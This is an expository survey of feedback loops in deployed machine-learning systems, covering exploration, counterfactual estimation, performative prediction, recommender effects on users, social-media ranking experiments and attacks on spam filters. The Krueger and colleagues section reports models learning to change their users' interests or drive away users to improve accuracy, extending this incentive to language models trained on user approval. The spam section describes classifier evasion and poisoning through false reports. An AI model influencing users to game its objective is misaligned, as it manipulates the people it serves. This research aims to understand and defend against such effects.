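Suppose a news site has two headlines, A and B, and room for one. Readers would click on A 5% of the time and on B 6% of the time, but the site doesn't know this, so it tries each headline on 100 people. A gets five clicks and B, by bad luck, gets four. (A headline with a true rate of 6% gets four or fewer clicks about 28% of the time.) The site now estimates a click rate of 5% for A and 4% for B, so it shows everyone A.

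After a million more showings, the estimate for A is very accurate, but the estimate for B is still based on the first 100. Retraining every minute doesn't help, because no new data about B arrives. An overestimate of B would have corrected itself. If B had started with eight clicks, the site would have shown it to everyone, and the estimate would soon have fallen to about 6%.

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) derive the same asymmetry for information filters in general. When a filter shows only the items it rates highly, feedback can reveal that a shown item is worse than predicted, but not that a hidden item is better. They use the term "blind spot" for the items that people are very unlikely to see.

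Exploration solves the problem in this example. Suppose the site has 100,000 showings a day and gives 5% of them to B, the headline it ranks second. B gets 5,000 showings and about 300 clicks. The standard error of a click rate measured on 5,000 showings is about a third of a percentage point, so one day is usually enough to show that B is better. The site switches, and daily clicks rise from 5,000 to 5,950. If the site then stopped exploring, it would get 6,000, so continuing to explore loses 50 clicks a day, or less than 1%.

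Exploration loses few clicks because there are only two headlines and they are almost equally good. With 1,000 alternatives, each would get five exploratory showings a day and would need almost three years to reach 5,000. If people clicked on a typical alternative only 1% of the time, exploration would lose 250 clicks a day instead of 50.

### Learning from a randomized log

Random choices can also help an operator estimate how a different version of the system would have performed. Bottou, Peters and colleagues worked out how to do this for ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012).

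Bottou and colleagues first show that a comparison from an ordinary log can mislead, because it can reverse when the data are split by another variable. Overall, people clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when the top ad's prediction was low. But when the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the second ad did worse below a top ad with a high prediction in both groups, with 4.8% against 5.1% in one and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other. The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with high predictions. Some other hidden factor could reverse the result again.

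Randomization removes this problem if the system logs the probability of each choice it makes, known as the propensity. The operator can then use inverse-propensity weighting:

estimated click rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢ* × *P*\*(*aᵢ*)/*P*(*aᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of showings, and *yᵢ* is 1 if showing *i* led to a click and 0 if it didn't. *P*(*aᵢ*) is the live system's probability of choosing the item it showed, and *P*\*(*aᵢ*) is the proposed system's probability of choosing that item.

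On the news site, *P* was 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. To estimate the result of always showing B, the operator counts each click on B 1/0.05 = 20 times and ignores clicks on A. The 300 clicks on B become 6,000, or 6% of 100,000 showings. In this simple case, B's own click rate gives the same figure. The weights are needed when the probabilities differ between readers, for example if the site shows B mostly to people who click on nearly everything. The same weights can be used in training, so that the model learns as if the system had chosen items more evenly.

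Reweighting can't estimate the effect of an option that the system never showed, because *P* is then zero and the log has no result to reweight. Very small probabilities make the estimate unreliable, since a single lucky click counts 1,000 times if *P* is 0.001. Bottou and colleagues therefore drop examples whose weights exceed a limit, and calculate how much the omission could have changed the estimate. If it could have changed the estimate a lot, the operator needs to explore other options, whereas more data of the same kind is enough to reduce ordinary sampling error.

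Bottou and colleagues tested the method on 22 million search pages over five weeks. An ad needed a minimum score to appear above the search results, and Bing multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used the log to estimate what would happen if the minimum were about 18% lower. Their estimates closely matched the results of a separate live test of that change. The randomization itself put slightly more ads above the search results but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

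These estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. Bing randomized each page separately, so the same person saw a mixture of settings, and researchers can't tell from the log whether people would learn to ignore ads after months of seeing more of them. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for how the system selected what to show, but not for lasting changes in users.

### Predictions that change the outcome

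A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Their theory uses a distribution map, *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Retraining then follows this rule:

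θ(next) = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces returns the same weights. The model already fits that data, so further retraining doesn't change it.

Suppose a video app predicts a show's weekly audience in thousands and promotes the show in proportion to the prediction. Ten thousand people would watch anyway, and each predicted viewer brings in ε actual viewers through promotion. If the app retrains on each week's audience, its predictions follow

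θ(next) = 10 + εθ

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of zero, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20, where the predictions settle. With ε = 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. A real app would eventually run out of viewers, and the formula would no longer apply.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

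ε < γ/β

In the general case, ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. This movement is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change with the weights or the data. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

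They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. A navigation app could come close to this. If it predicted that a back road would be clear, so many drivers might take the road that it jammed. After retraining, the app would predict a jam, drivers would stay away, and the road would be clear. Retraining more often would only make the predictions flip faster.

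The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who changed three of ten facts about themselves to get a better score. One form of retraining they tested took a single training step per round. It converged when applicants reacted weakly, although none of the settings met the condition for its theoretical guarantee.

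The theory is harder to apply to a production system, partly because the loss of a neural network doesn't normally have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, since people react only to the predictions. The value of ε is also unknown in practice, and an operator would have to deploy noticeably different models to measure it. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes only that people's reactions change smoothly, while other models of strategic behaviour specify what each person wants. The theory can therefore cover many kinds of reaction, but it can't predict how strong any of them will be.

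Operators may not recognize a feedback loop, because drift that a model causes can look like drift with an outside cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats distinguishing the two as a separate detection problem.

### A stable model may not be a good one

In the video example with ε = 0.5, the stable prediction of 20,000 viewers is exactly right, but half of those viewers came because of the promotion. The prediction's accuracy doesn't show whether promoting another show would have pleased more people.

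A stable model may not have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a film site that shows each visitor a predicted chance of liking a film. Suppose the film suits half of the visitors. If the site shows everyone 50%, the visitors it suits like it 70% of the time and the rest like it 30% of the time. Every ten-point change in the displayed score moves the true rate by two points in the same direction.

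| Model | Predictions for the two groups | Actual rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest error | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The second model exaggerates its scores, but people react more uniformly to exaggerated scores, which makes their reactions easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal, meaning only that it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the loss has enough curvature.

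Ordinary retraining settles on the honest 75% because each round treats the latest data as given. A training method that also accounted for the model's effect on people would move towards the exaggerated scores.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when models learn to exploit this kind of advantage. In their simplest test, a model had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average. Without influencing the numbers, the model could do no better than predict zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step, so the model could reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

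Models trained the ordinary way almost never learned the trick, because each update reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that happened to use the trick had lower errors later, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. When the population was large and selection was frequent, the models often learned the trick.

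A model can also learn to give up immediate reward for later reward without selection of this kind. In a second test, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, did so in three of five runs, even though it was meant to consider only immediate reward. It treated a correlation between its current and previous actions as a benefit of the current one.

The researchers next simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing readers' interests or by driving away readers who were hard to predict. With 20 copies and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Typically, only one type of reader remained after a few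 hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so it provides no evidence that real news has this effect. The simulation shows that selection can increase a model's use of such influence without any change to the stated goal. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra change in readers appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a test with a weak model could have missed it.

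A company makes a similar selection when it keeps whichever version of its recommender performs best after a month. The incentive can also arise in other systems trained on human feedback, including language models that learn from users' approval.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by moving the copies between separate simulated environments, so that each copy's changes mostly benefited the next copy to arrive. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender, and the paper doesn't establish why.

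### Users who become more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates users whose tastes never change, which isolates the effect of retraining on biased data. Each of the 100 users chooses one item per round, never the same item twice, and ten new items arrive every round.

Users knew their own tastes almost perfectly, but the order of the list strongly influenced their choices. A user had to expect about 1.7 times as much value from the second item as from the first to choose it instead, and 6.3 times as much from the tenth. Chaney and colleagues report that their results also held with other position effects.

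The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that had access to everyone's true tastes. In one setup, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds without personalized recommendations. In the other, they started the recommenders after ten rounds and retrained them in each of the remaining 90. They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in their choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and share five, the score is 5/15, or 33%.

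Recommenders trained only once made users slightly more alike than the ideal system did, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, all four common recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the effect grew over time. Users who got less value from their choices generally became more like the users they were paired with. Recommenders that made users about equally alike could still spread attention differently across items. Matrix factorization, for example, concentrated choices on fewer items than a system that matched item descriptions.

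The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of retraining. The repeatedly trained systems also started with a fifth as many rounds of data free of their own influence as the systems trained once. The systems trained once couldn't recommend items that arrived after training, so their influence may have faded as users worked through the older items.

The result also depends on how the researchers paired users. Chaney and colleagues paired users who were similar by the recommender's estimates, so the pairs could change after each retraining. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, running it 400 times instead of ten. They at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds in the program. With this pairing, matrix factorization and the system that matched item descriptions made users less alike than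 the ideal system did.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. If a recommender wrongly treats two people as similar and gives them the same list, Chaney and colleagues' measure is more likely to include that pair. Winecoff and colleagues' measure follows the same people throughout but can miss that error. Winecoff and colleagues add that recommendations might widen the range of items each person chooses while making people's choices more alike. Simulations with seemingly conflicting results on filter bubbles may therefore be measuring different effects.

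### Interests that grow with every click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allow tastes to change. They call a user's interests degenerate if they can move arbitrarily far from where they started. In the simplest version, repeated exposure to an item changes interest in it by a fixed rule:

interest(next) = (1 + *k*) × interest + *b*

If *k* is −0.1 and *b* is 0.1, interest settles at 1, as it might for someone who gets bored easily. If *k* is +0.1 instead, interest that starts above −1 grows without limit. So the sign of *k*, which the researchers chose, determines whether there is a problem.

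In the main simulation, a recommender picked five of 100 items at each step for a single user. For items that the user could get hooked on, each click raised the user's interest in the item by up to 0.01, and each time it was shown without a click, interest fell by the same amount. An interest of 0 meant a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 meant a 73% chance.

Interests changed most slowly with random recommendations. They changed faster with two methods that balance exploration against showing known favorites. Upper confidence bound (UCB) gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown, while Thompson sampling ranks items by click rates drawn at random from the plausible range for each. Recommenders that knew more about the user made the problem worse. Interests changed faster still with one that knew the user's current interests exactly, and fastest with one that knew which interests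 would grow most quickly.

Adding a little random exploration to the recommender that knew the user's current interests sped up the change, because it sometimes found items more habit-forming than the current favorites. Larger amounts slowed it again. The news site's 5% exploration share worked well because readers' tastes were fixed and the only problem was missing data. If showing an item also changes how much people want it, exploration can find the most habit-forming item.

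Jiang and colleagues also tried adding new items over 10,000 steps. About 500 additions were enough to stop runaway interests under random recommendations and almost enough under UCB. Thompson sampling needed about 50,000, one for every recommendation the user received. The two recommenders with access to the user's actual interests produced runaway interests even with that many additions.

Fresh items help because no single item has to appear often. A video platform may well receive enough new uploads, but Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent of one another and say that an "item" can also be a whole category. If someone is interested in conspiracy videos generally, a new conspiracy video does not count as a fresh item.

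### When damping works

Damping means limiting how much each retraining changes the model. One method is to move the model only halfway to the new best fit. Yoo and colleagues' PESO has a similar effect because it penalizes an adapter for moving away from its previous weights.

Whether this makes the loop stable depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose a navigation app predicts the number of cars on a road, θ, in hundreds, and drivers avoid roads with high predictions, so the actual number is 10 − 1.2θ. If the app starts with a prediction of 5 and fully retrains each time, its next predictions are 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and the swings keep getting wider. If it moves only halfway to the actual number each time, it predicts 4.5 and then settles at about 4.55.

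In the video example with ε = 1.2, each prediction pushes the audience further in the same direction. If the predictions start at zero and each update moves only halfway, they go to 5, 10.5 and 16.6. They grow more slowly but still without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights, which can make this case stable. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by 1.5, the predictions settle at about 33,000 viewers, but the actual audience is then 50,000, so they stay a third too low. The app could instead make its promotion depend less on the prediction, which would reduce ε itself. If ε fell below 1, the predictions would settle without the error that the penalty adds.

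All of these calculations assume that the same model always produces the same data. People don't behave that way, because they have memories and habits. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The time a viewer spends watching a video is the video's quality times the viewer's attention. After each video, attention halves and then rises by that video's quality. With quality held at 1, watch time settles at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time falls to 1, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and eventually approaches 0.5. A test that stopped after the first lower-quality video would record a loss of half, when the eventual loss is three-quarters.

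Dean and colleagues add that most simulators leave out content creators and treat the available items as fixed. If creators respond to what the recommender promotes, new uploads may increasingly resemble the old favorites, and they would then weaken the feedback loop less than new items did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

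## Field experiments and audits on live platforms

Experiments on live platforms measure how strongly people react to recommendations, which researchers have to choose themselves when they simulate feedback loops. Most of these experiments concern political posts on social media, where many people suspect a loop. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the suspected loop, in which users engage with posts that match their politics, the ranking algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same, and they become more polarized. Researchers have mostly tested one step of the loop at a time.

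### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately requested from Twitter the ten latest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

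The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier by 0.47. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent did not reliably show which political tweets people wanted.

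Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets in each person's feed by what that person said they wanted to see. Anger and partisanship both fell, but partisanship fell mainly because the new selection had fewer tweets from the other political side. Training on stated preferences could therefore make feeds one-sided in a different way, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

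Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a longer test on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the engagement-based feed made moral and in-group posts more visible, much as Milli and colleagues' results would suggest. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

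### Three months without a ranked feed

Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give some consenting users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. According to the research team's summary (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

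On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. The second figure doesn't fit the simplest theories of engagement ranking. For example, *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) uses a mathematical model of the loop between ranking and users, and concludes that engagement ranking fuels misinformation. Facebook's ranking may have worked differently because the company also deliberately demoted some unreliable sources.

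Despite the changes in content, the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party and its supporters). Two related experiments on Facebook also left polarization unchanged. One removed reshared posts, which cut the political news people saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of the news. The other showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

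Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the outside academics had the final say over the papers. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, say they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggest that three months may have been too short, that people had already used the platforms for years, or that they also get information elsewhere.

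### Turning ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that past use matters. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed, so the experiment turned ranking off for some people and on for others.

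Turning ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on political views, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Affective polarization didn't change significantly in either direction.

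The researchers' explanation is that ranking also changes whom people follow. After switching to the ranked feed, 11.7% of participants followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who turned ranking off kept following the accounts they already followed. In a smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds, using the ranked feed increased the number of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 60%.

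This agrees with simulations in which a recommender's early choices affect its later data. X's ranking influenced whom people followed, and the accounts they followed influenced what they saw next, even without ranking. But seven weeks of data don't show whether the effect grows with each round. The difference between turning ranking on and off might also exist because people who had chosen the chronological feed wanted more control over what they saw, and reacted differently to losing it. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the difference, but the researchers couldn't rule out unmeasured ones.

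If the explanation is right, a chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, since some of the accounts in it are there because the ranking once recommended them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison misses this long-term influence, and the 2020 experiment on Facebook has the same limitation.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking more precisely, using a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week it moved hostile posts down in some users' feeds and added them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

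Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before and after the experiment. Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 points lower. People also felt angrier while reading feeds with more hostile posts, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey taken after the experiment.

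*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used an extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings favored constructive posts, while others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 points. People shown the new rankings spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

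The six-month test did not produce a much larger effect than the one-week test, as might be expected if exposure made people more hostile and hostility led to more exposure. The comparison is rough because the two teams changed different posts and used different measures, and the longer test changed feeds only on desktop computers. Still, the results look more like a small, limited shift than the runaway interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

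### Bots that copy a person's viewing history

Critics feared that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step towards extreme videos. Viewing records alone can't show whether this happened, because someone who watches extreme videos may have gone looking for them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so YouTube had the same history for each. One bot then continued with the person's actual choices, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage. Any later difference between the bots reflects the person's choices rather than the shared history.

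Bots that relied only on YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. After roughly 30 videos, the sidebar no longer reflected the partisan history, while the homepage changed more gradually. They conclude that recommendations have, if anything, had a moderating effect since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

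This contradicts the idea that YouTube's recommender pushes every viewer further in the direction they were already heading. But a bot has no tastes that a video could change, so the method can't detect the growing interests that drive the loop in some simulations. The real viewing histories also came from people who had already seen recommendations. If YouTube had given someone a taste for partisan videos in 2018, the comparison would count that taste as the person's own preference.

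### How publishers and parties adapted to Facebook

People who post can also react to a ranking, as they did after Facebook changed its News Feed in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said the new ranking would favor interactions between friends and family, improve well-being and probably reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions".

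*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, draws on internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An internal scoring system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. A post with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with ten likes and ten significant comments would score 310, even if every comment was angry.

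By the autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, was complaining to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In an internal report from April 2019, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

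In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight on predicted reshares and comments further down a sharing chain, but only for civic and health posts. In early tests, this change had limited the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but didn't want to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the ranking was designed to raise.

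In its public reply, Facebook disputed the importance of the ranking change. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. In these replies, neither man denied that publishers and parties changed what they posted.

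The evidence has no control group, and some of the complaints came from organizations with a reason to blame Facebook, such as BuzzFeed, whose traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties in several countries described similar pressures, and Facebook's own researchers took the complaints seriously. The episode supports Dean and colleagues' objection to simulations that treat the available items as fixed. If publishers write angrier posts, a retrained model has more of them to rank and more angry comments to train on.

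### Why a test group misses part of the loop

When clicks from both groups in an experiment train the same model, changing one group's feed also affects the other group. This problem, called interference, violates an assumption that experiments normally rely on.

In the earlier video app example, 10,000 people would watch a show anyway, each predicted viewer adds half an extra viewer, and the audience is stable at 20,000. If the company halved the promotion for everyone, the audience would settle at 13,333, a drop of 6,667.

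The company tries the new setting on some users first, while one shared model keeps learning from all users. In the table, each group's audience is scaled up to the size of the whole app.

| Share of users in the test group | Shared prediction | Control audience | Test audience | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,900 | 19,950 | 14,975 | 4,975 |
| 50% | 16,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

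The 1% test underestimates the true drop by a quarter. The other 99% of users keep the prediction near 20,000, so the test group never experiences the lower predictions that would follow a full launch. The 50% test underestimates the drop by even more, because the shared prediction falls and reduces the control group's audience too.

A stronger loop makes the error larger. If each predicted viewer brought in 0.9 actual viewers and the company halved that to 0.45, a 1% test would show the audience falling by about 45%, while a full launch would cut it by 82%. The error reverses in a self-correcting loop. If drivers avoid roads predicted to be busy, a small test that changes how strongly they react to predictions would overstate the effect of a full launch.

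Ordinary A/B tests of update schedules can have the same problem if both versions learn from the same log. In browser-extension experiments, the platform's model chooses the posts before the extension rearranges them, and there are too few participants to change that model much. The 2020 Facebook experiment likewise left most users, and the publishers trying to reach them, on the old ranking. The extension and Facebook experiments measure how people respond to different posts, so small effects don't rule out larger ones if the whole platform changed.

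Stray and colleagues say that their design can't estimate the effects of changing the feed for everyone. They expect those effects to be larger, because less polarized users would share fewer polarizing posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. Facebook's experience in 2018 makes it plausible that creators would adapt, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

A company could reduce interference by training a separate model on each group's data. A 1% test group would supply little data, though, and both groups would still see posts from the same creators. Using different rankings in different countries would also separate many of the creators, but an election or a holiday in one country could then look like an effect of the ranking.

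## Spam, fraud and abuse filters under attack

Spammers and fraudsters earn money only when a filter is wrong, so they disguise what they send to get past the current model (evasion) or corrupt the data that will train the next one (poisoning). Publishers who changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking in 2018 did not depend on the ranking making mistakes.

### A game between a spammer and a filter

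*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats evasion as a game between two players. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and loses much more by blocking a legitimate email than by delivering spam. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam email that gets through, but loses some of it for every change made to disguise the email. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 units for a delivered email and loses one for each added word, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.

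The filter was naive Bayes, a common method at the time, which gives each word a score:

score = ln[*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)]

The filter adds up the scores and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a spam email is 5 points over the threshold, and the spammer knows harmless words that each lower the total by 1.2. The spammer needs to add five of them to get the email through. This costs 5 of the 20 units that a delivered email earns, leaving a profit of 15.

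The operator can respond by working out which emails a spammer would produce as disguises. In the game, the probability that a spam email arrives with text *x*′ becomes

*P*(*x*′ after disguise | spam) = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every text *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

Suppose half of all email is spam, and one spam email in 1,000 has a text that the filter blocks. The easiest disguise turns it into a text found in one legitimate email in 100,000 and, until now, in one spam email in a million. An ordinary filter calculates that this second text is ten times as likely to be legitimate as spam. But if spammers always use the disguise, about 1,001 spam emails in a million will have the second text, making it about 100 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

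Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The table shows how many of the spam emails got through.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates disguises |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter did so well partly because it was given exact information about the spammer's costs and methods. The spammer also had complete information about the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a filter this well, and studied how an attacker could learn about one by testing it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple linear filters, so keeping a model secret gives only limited protection.

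Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, training a new model on the latest emails each time. The filter's results kept swinging between two levels. Once the spammer's added words became common in spam, the new model stopped treating them as harmless. The spammer then switched to other words, the old ones disappeared from spam, and the next model treated the old words as harmless again. Forgetting older spam let the same trick work repeatedly, though forgetting can help a recommender keep up with changing tastes. A filter that kept older spam in its training data might have avoided the cycle.

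Fraudsters also adapt to avoid detection. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of a thief who learns that one huge payment attracts attention and makes many smaller ones instead. Ordinary methods for handling drift don't fully address this, because they account for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the filter.

### Response times at Facebook

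*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes this contest in a production system that was checking 25 billion actions a day by March 2011. The paper divides each attack into four phases. In the first, nobody has noticed the attack. In the second, Facebook has noticed it and is preparing a response. In the third, the response works, and in the fourth, the attacker has noticed the response and is looking for a way around it. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

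In one phishing attack on Facebook, messages led people to a fake page that stole their passwords. The attacker then used each stolen account to message the victim's friends, so the attack grew faster as it spread. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour, responded immediately, and improved its response while returning the accounts to their owners.

Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, responding today produces 20 false positives, compared with 1,000 tomorrow. Facebook's engineers could therefore load new models and rules without restarting the service, and some models received new training data at least once a second.

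Facebook hid its responses to lengthen the later phases. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages, but the intended victims couldn't, so a quick look at the sending account didn't reveal that the messages had been hidden. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) reports that Google kept Gmail's spam scores private for similar reasons. Sorting the spam folder by score would have given Google more useful labels by encouraging people to find and report wrongly blocked email, but it would also have helped spammers test their messages.

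Facebook also preferred signals that attackers would find hard to change. Attackers can easily reword a message, but sending it from a new internet address is harder. When Facebook started using addresses as a signal, attackers had to send their messages through proxies and networks of hijacked computers, which made attacks more expensive but didn't end them. Addresses were useless against malicious software on a victim's own computer, because the messages came from the victim's usual address. In those cases Facebook relied mainly on complaints from recipients.

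### False reports to Gmail

User reports can also mislead a filter, even when everyone is honest. Taylor and colleagues point out that Gmail users label only the filter's mistakes, and many never label anything. Suppose 10,000 copies of a new spam email reach people's inboxes and 30% of the recipients report it. If Google treated every unreported email as legitimate, the next model would train on 3,000 copies labeled as spam and 7,000 labeled as legitimate. Google used several rules of thumb to avoid such errors when choosing training examples.

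In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google, where Bursztein led anti-abuse research, recorded at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report whether any of them changed what Gmail delivered, so this is strong evidence that spammers try to poison filters but not that they succeed. Developers of chatbots that learn from the public have to guard against the same tactic.

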